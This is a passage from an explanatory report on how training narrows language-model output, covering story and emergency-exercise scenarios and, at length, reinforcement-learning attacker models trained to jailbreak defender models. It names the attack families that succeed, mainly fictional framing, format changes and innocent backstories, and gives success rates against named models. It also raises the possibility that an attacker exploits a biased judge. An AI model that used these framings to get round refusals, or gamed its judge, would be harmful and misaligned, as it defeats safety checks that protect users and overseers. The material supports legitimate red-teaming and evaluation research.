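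On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. The drop was smaller on the 100 queries, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, and occurred mostly among models released since 2025. The team repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time.

The fall in variety between models is therefore fairly well established, but its size depends heavily on the task, and it is smaller for queries that real people typed. Patel and colleagues also treated each model's whole list of uses as one text, so part of the fall might come from lists becoming more alike in layout or length. They took only one answer per model, so their result is that a second model adds less variety than it used to, not that each model repeats itself more. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested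 repetition within a model, the 15 newer models had an average similarity of 0.805 on metaphors, much like the older ones.

### Why models narrow

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) lists several causes of narrowing and notes that researchers have most consistently named post-training as the main one. Post-training could cause narrowing in several ways, though some evidence suggests that the problem starts elsewhere.

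One explanation concerns the people who rate answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias, and report finding it in datasets of human preferences. A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose an answer's reward is its quality $q$ plus a bonus $\alpha \ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that answer before training. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, with some weight $\beta$. The best the model can then do is

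$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{\,q/\beta}.$$

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor cancels, leaving the temperature formula with $T = 1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, training has the same effect as halving the temperature. In the earlier table, that nearly eliminates "resigns", though no rater thought the insider story was any worse. Doubling the temperature would reverse this for a single word, but a full scenario might become incoherent before its plots became more varied.

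Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured where the loss occurs. They used Olmo 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. One version, Think, learned to reason at length before answering, and another, Instruct, to answer directly. Both went through fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferred and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. A third version had only reinforcement learning. The figures are changes in mean pairwise distance, as a share of the original model's, averaged over 15 tasks:

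| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitating example answers, before any reward was involved. Think's examples came from only two other models, which may be why it lost so much so early. Instruct began as a copy of the fine-tuned Think and regained some variety from a broader mix of examples. Preference training also removed a good deal of variety where some remained, which is consistent with typicality bias.

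The table shows little harm from reinforcement learning alone, but that training largely rewarded things such as correct maths and working code. On creative writing, the model trained this way kept nearly all its variety but wrote no better than the original model, winning about half of its head-to-head comparisons. Think and Instruct won more than 97% of theirs but lost 63% of their variety. Planners are likely to prefer a model that writes better, and so to get one with less variety.

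In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the narrowing further back, to the raw text a model first learns from. They took a model without post-training and taught it the format of a metaphor with 30 examples, none of them about the five test topics, which included time. The model still strongly favoured particular metaphors for four of the five. Adding one example that used a topic's existing favourite raised that favourite's share to between 48% and 92%, while adding one example of an odd comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

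The team concludes that fine-tuning on examples can reveal and amplify a favourite but can't introduce one. That is too strong, since the model did eventually learn an odd metaphor from five to seven copies. The experiment also covers only five topics and one small model. Still, it suggests that a model's favourites come from its pretraining data and that post-training determines how far they dominate. If so, adding a few unusual incidents to the training examples won't increase variety much.

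The chat format also seems to make answers less varied. Chat software wraps each request in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small chat models the same tasks with and without the template. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. One Llama model's short stories had a mean pairwise distance of 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without. The template also weakened the effect of temperature, and asking for creativity restored only part of the lost variety on most tasks.

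Fortier and colleagues saw something similar in models that had never had post-training. Starting the text with "Sure! Happy to help." made one of them compare time to a river in 87% of its answers. Perhaps models give the safe answer whenever something signals a helpful assistant. A planner using a chat window can't remove the template, though, and may not want to, because Yun and colleagues found that answers without it were lower in quality.

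### When a narrower range is an improvement

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compare a model's output with human work that was probably in its training data. They define monoculture as less variation in some attribute of the output than in that source. Across 742 books, average sentiment in human reviews ranged from 0 to 1, while in reviews by a Llama 2 chat model it was mostly above 0.85. The model wrote positive reviews of books that had divided human readers, and changing the temperature or asking for a particular reviewer's voice didn't solve the problem.

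On programming problems, the same kind of narrowing was partly good. The models used fewer different algorithms than people did, but their solutions were more often correct and efficient. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only, to see how much of the loss came from making fewer mistakes. On one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the lost variety was among correct answers, and the rest came from making fewer mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% was among correct answers.

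Some narrowing of exercise scenarios would be welcome for the same reason, for example if fewer scenarios got the number of generators in a hospital wrong. But Wu and colleagues also point out that if programmers everywhere receive similar code, they may end up with the same security holes. Hospitals that use similar scenarios could likewise end up with the same gaps in their preparation.

### From stories to threats

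Some of this probably carries over to exercise scenarios. A request for a hospital emergency is just as open-ended, and it goes to the same models through the same chat template. A scenario is also partly a story. If post-training strengthens the answers a model was already likely to give, models may default to ransomware when asked for a cyber exercise, though this is a guess until someone counts how often it appears.

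Other features of exercises make the size of the effect hard to predict. The queries in *Artificial Hivemind* were at most 200 characters, whereas a planner may supply pages about the site, its equipment and its risk register. Those details should make one hospital's scenarios differ from another's, and a planner can force variety by naming a different hazard each time. If planners everywhere write similar briefs, however, the briefs themselves may make the scenarios similar. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) warns of this for banks and reports that the severity of the generated scenarios depended mainly on the prompt.

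The comparison with Reddit's writers may also overstate how varied human planners' scenarios are. Reddit's writers compete for votes, and a surprising plot presumably helps. Emergency planners work from templates and recent incidents, so the gap between them and a model could be much smaller. On the other hand, models might be narrower about threats than about stories, which researchers can't test by asking for metaphors about time. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so models may avoid some kinds of attack altogether.

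None of these studies asked models and planners to write scenarios from the same brief and compared the two sets. The closest evidence comes from related tasks. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of risks from AI agents at work, generated 8,356 risk scenarios and had workers rate 450 of them. On five-point scales, the average ratings were 4.03 for plausibility but only 2.96 for originality. The stories in the Hamburg study were similarly believable and typical. But the workers rated each scenario separately, and a set of unoriginal scenarios can still cover every hazard on a register.

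*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a language model to play a panel of experts estimating the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts differed less from each other than the real ones did. The smaller spread might reflect genuine agreement, or it might come from one model producing similar estimates for every expert it played. The panel was also estimating the risk of a threat someone had already chosen, which is easier than thinking of the threats.

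Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving the same brief to several models and several experienced planners, then labeling each scenario by its hazard and by what the staff have to do. It may be hard to ensure that the planners write their scenarios without a model, given what happened to Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot. Using exercises from before 2022 would avoid that problem but miss threats that have appeared since.

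## Attacker models trained only to succeed

The narrowing described so far is a side effect of training models to be helpful. Developers also train models specifically to attack other models in tests. Because they control the whole training process, they can measure how varied the attacks are before training and after every update. Tava (2026) found in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* that the attacks became nearly 40% less varied while their first-attempt success rate rose from almost zero to well over half.

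### Attacker, defender and judge

This kind of training uses three models. The attacker model receives a harmful request from a public list and writes a message meant to get the defender model to comply. The defender answers, and a judge model scores how far the attack succeeded. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write messages that score well. In co-training, the defender also learns, usually to refuse the attacks that have just worked.

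Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, built such a loop at Microsoft and called it AdvGRPO. Their larger attacker, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 23% of unseen requests before training and 79% afterwards. When it could send several messages in a row, training raised its success rate from 59% to 90%. Multi-message attacks also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models the attacker had not encountered before.

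But the attacks became repetitive. The attacker presented nearly every request as part of a work of fiction. The team tried two ways to make the attacker's word choice more random. A bonus for randomness raised the mean pairwise distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 and cut the success rate from 84% to 73%, but it mostly changed surface details of the story. A larger bonus made the text incoherent. The other method didn't change variety or success much. Raising the temperature has the same limitation.

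AdvGRPO's comparison of methods has no figure for the untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much variety was lost. The attacker was also told to use a particular strategy and earned part of its reward for doing so, which could make attacks similar even if reinforcement learning had no effect. Tava's experiments include an untrained baseline and let the attacker choose its strategy.

### How an attack earns its score

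Both teams used group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, and the training program compares each attack's reward with the group's average. If attack $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attacker more likely to write that text again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

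In Tava's version, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433$, or about −0.58. If only one of the sixteen attacks succeeded, its advantage would be about +3.87. If all sixteen succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request.

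This calculation doesn't compare the attacks with one another, so a successful attack scores no higher for being different from the others. If three of the four successes are near copies and the fourth takes a completely different approach, all four still score +1.73.

One might expect equal scores to preserve the balance between two approaches that work equally well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why they don't. In their simplified model, a program chooses from a fixed list of outcomes, and training changes the ratio between any two of them at the rate

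$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the average reward. The probability appears on the right-hand side because the program practises its common choices more often. If two outcomes have the same advantage, the more common one pulls further ahead.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker uses a fictional framing in 30% of its attempts and a change of format in 10%, and that both always work. The other 60% of its attempts always fail. Under the equation, by the time 90% of attempts succeed, the fictional framing makes up 80% of all attempts and the change of format still makes up 10%. At 99% success, the shares are about 95% and 4%. The ratio between them has grown from three to one to 24 to one, although both approaches always worked equally well. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would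 change the speed of this process but not its path.

Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which is true of their idealised model. Real attacker models don't choose from a fixed list, and developers can stop training early. The equation also leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, though a weak penalty may not help much. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), toy models trained with such a penalty learned to produce valid outputs more than 99% of the time but lost most of their variety. This happened with all eight starting models tested.

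### Three runs with a success-only reward

Tava's first study paired a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker with a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. After every second attacker update, the defender trained on some of the successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given. Tava ran the experiment three times from different random starting points, with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates in each run.

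After every update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests that were not part of its training. Attack diversity retention, or ADR, compares the spread of these attacks with that of the untrained attacker's:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}.$$

Here $d_b$ is the mean pairwise distance among the attacks on request $b$. The measure excludes distances between attacks on different requests, so a change of subject isn't counted as a change of approach. Before training, Tava decided to count variety as reduced only if ADR and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective.

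| Attacker updates | ADR in runs 1, 2 and 3 | ADR matched for length | Success of the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| 8 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 1.29, 0.86, 0.99 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 16 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.89, 0.99 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 24 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 0.71, 0.68, 0.72 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after 24 updates. The success column gives the share of the 26 requests on which the first of the eight attacks beat the original, untrained defender, so it measures what the attacker learned, unaffected by changes in the defender.

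Variety increased at first in two of the runs. In run 1, ADR reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Perhaps the attacker mostly learns to avoid its usual failures early in training, before it has found anything that reliably works. A developer who measured variety only in the first few updates could conclude that training had made the attacks more varied.

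Tava decided to stop after seeing that all three intervals were below 0.75 at update 22, and also considered the budget. Stopping based on results can exaggerate an effect, but ADR typically changed by only about 0.05 between updates, so the timing can't explain a drop of nearly 0.4 in all three runs.

ADR also has the same weaknesses as mean pairwise distance. An attacker that had settled on two very different templates could still score well. The near-duplicate share is a useful second check, and it rose in every run, from 0–5% to 13–21%.

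### Longer attacks look more alike

The attacks also grew longer during training. By the end, the average attack was nearly twice its original length in run 1, only 16% longer in run 2 and about twice its original length in run 3. Embeddings of long texts tend to be closer together than embeddings of short ones. Among the untrained attacker's messages, the shortest third of pairs had a mean distance of about 0.25 and the longest third about 0.20. Some of the fall in ADR might therefore reflect length rather than strategy.

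Tava checked this by sorting pairs of attacks into three bands by length and comparing trained with untrained attacks only within each band. With this correction, the final ADR is about 0.70 instead of about 0.62, so the loss of variety is about 30% rather than nearly 40%. The correction matters more in the middle of training. After 16 updates, run 3 appeared to have lost a fifth of its variety, but nearly all of that loss disappears when attacks are matched for length.

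The length correction is incomplete because the longest band has no upper limit and nearly all the trained attacks in runs 1 and 3 fall into it. Run 2 is more informative because its attacks hardly grew. It still lost as much variety as the others, and its ADR was 0.68 after matching for length. Length therefore exaggerates the loss but probably doesn't account for most of it. The matched intervals all lie below 1, but their upper ends are between 0.75 and 0.84, so none of the runs would strictly meet Tava's criterion on this measure.

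### From many families of attack to a few

Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families by automatically matching each one to the closest of seven short descriptions. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Format transformation, which asks for the content in another form, fell from 53% to 16%.

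Across all runs pooled, the effective number of families fell from 3.8 to 3.0. This is a smaller loss than you would expect from the 63%, because one favourite partly replaced another. The runs differed a good deal. In run 1, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes at the last update, and the effective number of families was only about two. In run 3, it made up 32% and contextual manipulation (an innocent-looking backstory) made up 30%, and the effective number never fell below about 3.5.

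Run 3 nevertheless ended with almost the same ADR as run 1, so its attacks must have become more alike within each family. Later analysis showed this clearly in one of the runs, where the mix of families became more even while the mean distance between attacks in the same family fell from 0.208 to 0.130. A red team that counted only families would have recorded an improvement. Families this broad can hide a narrowing, as can a broad entry in a hospital's risk register.

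### Where the variety goes

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested six possible causes of the narrowing:

- The defender might learn to block most approaches, leaving the attacker with only a few.
- Some approaches might simply work better than others from the start.
- The reward might reinforce whatever happens to succeed.
- Each update uses at most 512 of the attacks with a non-zero advantage, and the selection might be lopsided.
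- A few very large updates might push the attacker into a corner.
- The measure itself might be misleading.

The second study compared three versions of the training. One repeated the earlier co-training, one froze the defender in its original state, and one halved the attacker's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. Each version ran once.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
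|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacks narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen, and the two arms ended at nearly the same level, which suggests that the defender's learning didn't cause the narrowing. Tava concludes that a learning defender delays the loss of variety by about six updates but doesn't prevent it. The delay makes sense, since once the defender learns to refuse the most common attack, the attacker can do better by trying others.

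The delay is less certain than it looks in the table. The frozen arm's first two updates moved the attacker very far from its original state. Both came before the first defender update, when the two arms still had identical settings, yet the arms' ADRs already differed by 0.16 after the second update. The frozen arm may therefore have narrowed early partly by chance. This doesn't affect the finding that freezing the defender fails to prevent narrowing.

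Halving the learning rate preserved more variety, but the attacker also learned more slowly. When Tava compared the arms at checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.93 with co-training, 0.75 with the half learning rate and 0.68 with the frozen defender. These averages rest on very few checkpoints, but they suggest that part of the apparent benefit came from the attacker having learned less by the time training stopped. Large updates are also unlikely to be the main cause of the lost variety, since the arm with the half learning rate had none and still lost 29%.

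The selection of attacks for training was the easiest explanation to rule out, because the selected attacks were as varied as the full set, to within 2%, and contained a similar mix of families.

### Why the reward is the main suspect

The two remaining causes work together. Some approaches succeed more often, and rewarding only success then makes them more common. Tava found signs of both. In all three arms up to update 12, an attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous round had succeeded. In the first study's runs, successful attacks were also less varied than the full set of attacks at all 72 updates, so training that favours successes favours a narrower group from the start.

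By the last few updates, more than 80% of the co-trained attacker's messages began with the same four words, even though they were about different requests. Messages with that opening were only moderately more successful than the rest, succeeding 62% of the time compared with 52%.

ADR can fall even if an attacker keeps every approach that works, because it counts all valid attacks, whether or not they succeed. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes giving up failed attempts, which is ordinary learning, from concentrating on fewer kinds of success, which is collapse. Nearly all of the untrained attacker's attacks failed, so some of the variety lost in training may have been among failed attacks.

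A rough calculation from the first study's figures suggests that successful attacks lost about 25% to 30% of their variety during training. The spread among successful attacks was 73% to 87% of the spread among all attacks early in training and 80% to 92% at the end, but the spread among all attacks had fallen by about a third. The estimate is crude because few requests had more than one successful attack at the start. Still, it suggests that overall variety fell partly because the attacker used a narrower range of attacks that worked, and not only because it stopped failing.

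The evidence that the reward reduces variety is still circumstantial. Tava never changed the reward to see whether the attacks would stay varied, and didn't measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. One result counts against the explanation. In the first study's runs, a family of attacks that was unusually common among the successes at one update did not reliably become more common at the next, with correlations of only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. The families may be too broad to show the effect, but if a strong version of the theory were true, the correlations should be higher.

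Attacker models can also narrow when they are trained for more than success. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues rewarded attacks for coherence and faithfulness to the request as well as for success, and their attacker still narrowed. Neither this scheme nor one based on success alone rewards attacks for being different, which would explain why some developers add a reward for novelty.

### Why counting shared words found nothing

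Tava also compared attacks on the same request by the three-word sequences they shared. The average distance between attacks did not decline by this measure. It was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the first update and stayed within about 4% of that value throughout training.

The measure could barely register a change in repetition, because two attacks can follow the same plan and share hardly any three-word sequences. Suppose two 50-word messages obviously follow the same template but share only their first four words. Each contains 48 sequences, two of which appear in both. The measure divides these two by the 94 different sequences in the pair and subtracts the result from 1, giving a distance of 0.98, which means almost completely different. A planner who checked a set of tabletop scenarios for copied phrases would miss shared plans in the same way.

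Embedding distance and the shared opening did show a change, so the conflict between the measures isn't a strong reason to doubt the narrowing. But one program produced all the embeddings and also assigned the family labels, so the results from the embeddings and the labels aren't independent. Nobody has had people read the attacks and say which ones use the same strategy.

### How far the results carry

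Tava's findings come from one fairly small attacker and one smaller defender, both with publicly available weights. Each attack was a single message, and a single judge decided whether it had succeeded. If the judge is biased toward counting stories as successes, the attacker may have learned to exploit that bias. The ADR figures come from 26 requests that Tava consulted throughout the experiment, and Tava never scored the separate requests reserved for a final test. In the second study, each arm had only one run, so small differences between arms mean little.

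The general pattern doesn't depend on Tava's measurements, however. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) used problems with several correct answers that a program can tell apart, such as different ways to colour the points of a network, so it needed neither embeddings nor a judge model. After training that rewarded any correct answer equally, a 3-billion-parameter model gave less varied correct answers in 14 of 15 comparisons. On one set of 128 programming problems, the model solved 73 in more than one way before training and, in one case, only 22 afterwards.

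They also tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All seven averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions, although some problems had hundreds. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every network correctly in one test, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. The team couldn't compare these models with their earlier, untrained versions, so the test doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the narrowness. It does suggest that the problem isn't limited to small models.

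The loss of variety in Tava's runs is much larger than the 7% that Karouzos and colleagues found after reinforcement learning alone. The two results are compatible because the 7% covers many kinds of task, whereas Tava measured variety on the task the attacker was rewarded for. A general-purpose model that occasionally writes an attack may therefore keep more variety than one trained specifically to attack.

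OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a specialist attacker trained on a far larger scale and rewarded for causing valid failures in a collection of defenders that were learning at the same time. OpenAI writes that stronger defenders force the attacker to find more diverse attacks. This is more optimistic than Tava's finding that a learning defender only delays the loss of variety. Both could be right, because one trick is less likely to work against many different defenders, and Tava's defender was trained only briefly between rounds. An early version of GPT‑Red discovered a new class of attack, but an attacker can find something new and then use little else, and OpenAI reports no measurement of variety.

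### What a high success rate hides

Suppose a bank hires a red team to test its customer service chatbot and learns that 170 of 200 attacks succeeded. The 85% success rate shows that the chatbot is easy to break, but not how many different ways it can be broken. If 160 of the successes used one approach, the bank has learned a lot about one weakness but little about any others. If it blocked that approach, the same 200 attacks would succeed only 5% of the time, and the bank might think the chatbot was nearly safe even though the red team had hardly tried anything else.

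A success-trained attacker can easily leave this impression, because it may rarely use approaches that still work. Late in the second study, messages without the common opening made up less than a fifth of the co-trained attacker's output, but about half of them succeeded. A list of successful attacks also doesn't show why an approach is missing from it. In Tava's first study, claims of official authority made up 0.7% of successes early on and none at the end. A client who saw only the successes would not know whether the defender had learned to resist such claims or the attacker had stopped making them.

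The risk grows when developers use the attacks to train a defender. After co-training, the failure rate of Bullwinkel and colleagues' best defender fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only from 39% to 24% on a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in practice. The team suggests that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the weaker result. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. The model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this figure is weaker evidence of how it handles kinds of attack that GPT-Red rarely writes. OpenAI also continues to use human and outside red teams.

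Success rates are also hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a rate is meaningful only relative to the requests the attacker tried, the definition of success and how repeated attempts are counted. At the end of Tava's first study, the three attackers succeeded on 58% to 81% of requests when only the first attack counted, and on 100% when success on any of eight attacks counted. A client who compared one red team's first-attack rate with a competitor's eight-attack rate could easily choose the wrong supplier.

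A high success rate is enough if the client only wants to know whether a system can be broken, since one working attack shows that it can. A client who wants to know what to fix should ask how many attacks in each family were tried, how many succeeded, and how varied the attacks were. Exercise planners face a similar choice even when no reinforcement learning is involved. If they keep only the scenarios that staff fail most often, the programme may be demanding but test the same weakness every time.

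## Attacker models rewarded for variety

To keep an attacker model from settling on one approach that works, developers can add a reward for variety, or they can list kinds of attack and search until they have an example of each. Both methods usually raise measured variety. But someone has to define what makes two attacks different, and the attacker will vary its attacks in whatever way satisfies that definition.

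### Early methods

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a novelty bonus. Their program stores every attack written during training and compares each new one with the store, both by shared word sequences and by embeddings. A trick that always works therefore pays less each time the attacker repeats it. In words, the reward is

$$\text{reward} = \text{success} + \lambda_1 \cdot \text{novelty} + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{randomness} - \beta \cdot \text{drift},$$

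where the drift penalty keeps the text close to natural language. With a very small attacker of 137 million parameters, the attacks became more varied and succeeded at least as often.

The embedding part of this bonus adds up the similarities to all earlier attacks, so it can rate a copy as more novel than a new attack. Suppose the store holds ten attacks, one of them wholly unlike the other nine. An exact copy of that one has a total similarity of 1, while a new attack with a similarity of 0.2 to each of the ten has a total of 2 and so counts as less novel. The bonus may also become less effective during training, since *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards of this kind encourage variety at first but less so as training continues.

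At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, closed the loophole by comparing each new attack with its closest predecessor only. The attacker receives a goal from a long, varied list and makes several attempts at it. Each attempt after the first earns

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t}\, \text{sim}(\text{new attack}, \text{attempt } t).$$

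In one version, the team first removed the part of the embedding that reflects the goal, so that only a change of style would count. They also multiplied the rewards for success and variety, so an attacker couldn't make up for repetition by succeeding more often. The results below come from attacks on GPT-4 Turbo, with three runs of each trained version:

| Attacker | Distance between attacks | Distance in style | Success |
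|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success reward only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals, one attempt per goal in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Varied goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Training for success alone kept about 8% of the untrained attacker's variety, and the best version kept about 60%. The style reward did best on style, but the attacker was trained to raise that quantity. The curiosity bonus's results varied widely across its three runs, and Beutel and colleagues found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite the higher score.

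The success column counts any reply that broke a general content policy. When the team counted only replies that met the attacker's assigned goal, success fell to 15% for the single-attempt version and 3% for the versions with several attempts. The attackers had largely ignored their goals, so a varied list of goals didn't produce equally varied failures. The attackers also padded attacks with arbitrary text, an easy way to make them look different, so the team added a penalty for length.

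*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) finds attacks through quality-diversity search, without training the attacker model. The search uses a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack, and keeps only the best attack found so far in each of the 100 cells. One style can therefore fill at most ten cells, however well it works. At each step, a language model rewrites an existing attack to fit a different cell. A judge then compares the defender's reply to the new attack with its reply to the attack already in that cell, and the more successful attack stays.

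After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the attacks in the grid succeeded against two Llama models and 98% against two weaker ones. The program picks the cell before the rewriting model starts, since that model might otherwise leave out whole categories. As a result, no classifier checks whether a finished attack belongs in its cell. One of the two success measures checks the kind of harm, but neither checks the style, so a full grid may hold fewer than ten styles.

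### A diversity term with mixed results

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train an attacker model that could pursue goals it had not seen in training. For each goal, a large language model at NVIDIA wrote about 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise the request. The attacker's instructions included one of each, so much of the variety came from the instructions. The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on goals seen in training, up from 34% before training, and 29% of the time on new goals, up from 21%. A version trained against a different defender reached 38% on new goals. After training, successful attacks were still slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

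The team then added a term that rewarded attacks for being unlike a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one setup, the term slightly lowered success on familiar goals, raised it on unfamiliar ones, and made successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's. In the setup that had worked best without the term, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. The team ran each setup only once. They also always gave the two rewards equal weight, so a smaller weight on diversity might have avoided the collapse. When Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks, they couldn't identify anything the term had added.

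The gain on unfamiliar goals may be partly because the term kept the attacker from specialising. Without it, success on some of those goals peaked early in training and then declined. However, the term compares new attacks only with old ones, not with each other, so an attacker could earn the bonus by writing the same unusual attack every time. Similarly, a planner who asks a model for twelve scenarios unlike last year's could get twelve versions of the same new scenario.

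### Separating the method from the subject

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, checked what embedding distance responds to before they rewarded it. They compared attacks that shared a harmful request, a strategy or both. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, the average similarities were:

| What the two attacks share | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Request and strategy | 0.72 |
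| Request only | 0.65 |
| Strategy only | 0.35 |

Changing the strategy lowered similarity by 0.07, and changing the request lowered it by 0.37. With other embeddings and lists, changing the request still had two to three times the effect of changing the strategy. A reward for plain distance therefore mostly encourages an attacker model to change the request.

Tava's attack diversity retention (ADR) avoids this problem by comparing only attacks on the same request, but the table suggests another. If an attacker went from using a different strategy every time to using the same one every time, the average distance would fall only from 0.35 to 0.28, an ADR of about 0.81. Across all four combinations of embedding and list, the ADR would be between 0.71 and 0.81. An attacker could therefore lose all variety in strategy without meeting Tava's criterion of 0.75. Tava's result of about 0.62 would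 have to mean that attacks also became alike in other ways, which fits the finding that they became more alike within each family. This comparison is rough because Tava used different attacks and a different embedding.

CoFiBreak rewards variety at two levels. At the coarse level, a language model labels the strategies in each attack from a fixed list, and rarer strategies earn more. For an attack that uses a single strategy $k$, the reward is

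$$R_{\text{strategy}} = -\ln \bar p_k,$$

where $\bar p_k$ is that strategy's share of the effective attacks in the group. Take the earlier example of sixteen attacks with four successes, three of them near copies. The strategy reward is 0.29 for each copy and 1.39 for the fourth attack. After the program standardises these rewards and adds them at the team's weight of 0.7, the copies' advantage falls from +1.73 to about +1.33, and the fourth attack's rises from the same level to about +2.94.

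The coarse reward doesn't stop an attacker from reusing the same character or layout within a strategy. The program therefore uses a fine-level reward, which removes the request from each attack's embedding and favors distance from the closest attack in the group and from similar attacks earlier in training. Only attacks above a threshold of effectiveness can earn either reward, so the attacker gains nothing from unusual attacks that fail.

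Within ten tries, CoFiBreak beat the small Llama model it was trained against on 98.8% of the requests in a standard set. Its diversity score was 0.36, compared with 0.17 for SEMA, an attacker trained for success that beat the model almost as often. Song and colleagues then took equal numbers of successful attacks from each attacker and counted the strategies used, based on a separate list of 397 strategies. CoFiBreak found 1.9 times as many as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

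SEMA had the lowest diversity score of the attackers that send several messages, so these multiples probably overstate the new method's advantage. But CoFiBreak found more strategies than every other attacker in that test. The most effective strategies differed between defenders, so a company that compared models using an attacker that relies mostly on one strategy would learn mainly which model resists that strategy.

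Attacks could be made more varied with little loss of success, but only up to a point. In a smaller test on 30 requests, doubling the weight of the diversity rewards lowered success within five tries from 93% to 73%. Removing the effectiveness threshold raised the diversity score from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut first-try success from 67% to 41%. The fine reward contributed more to the score than the coarse one.

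### Strategies that nobody listed

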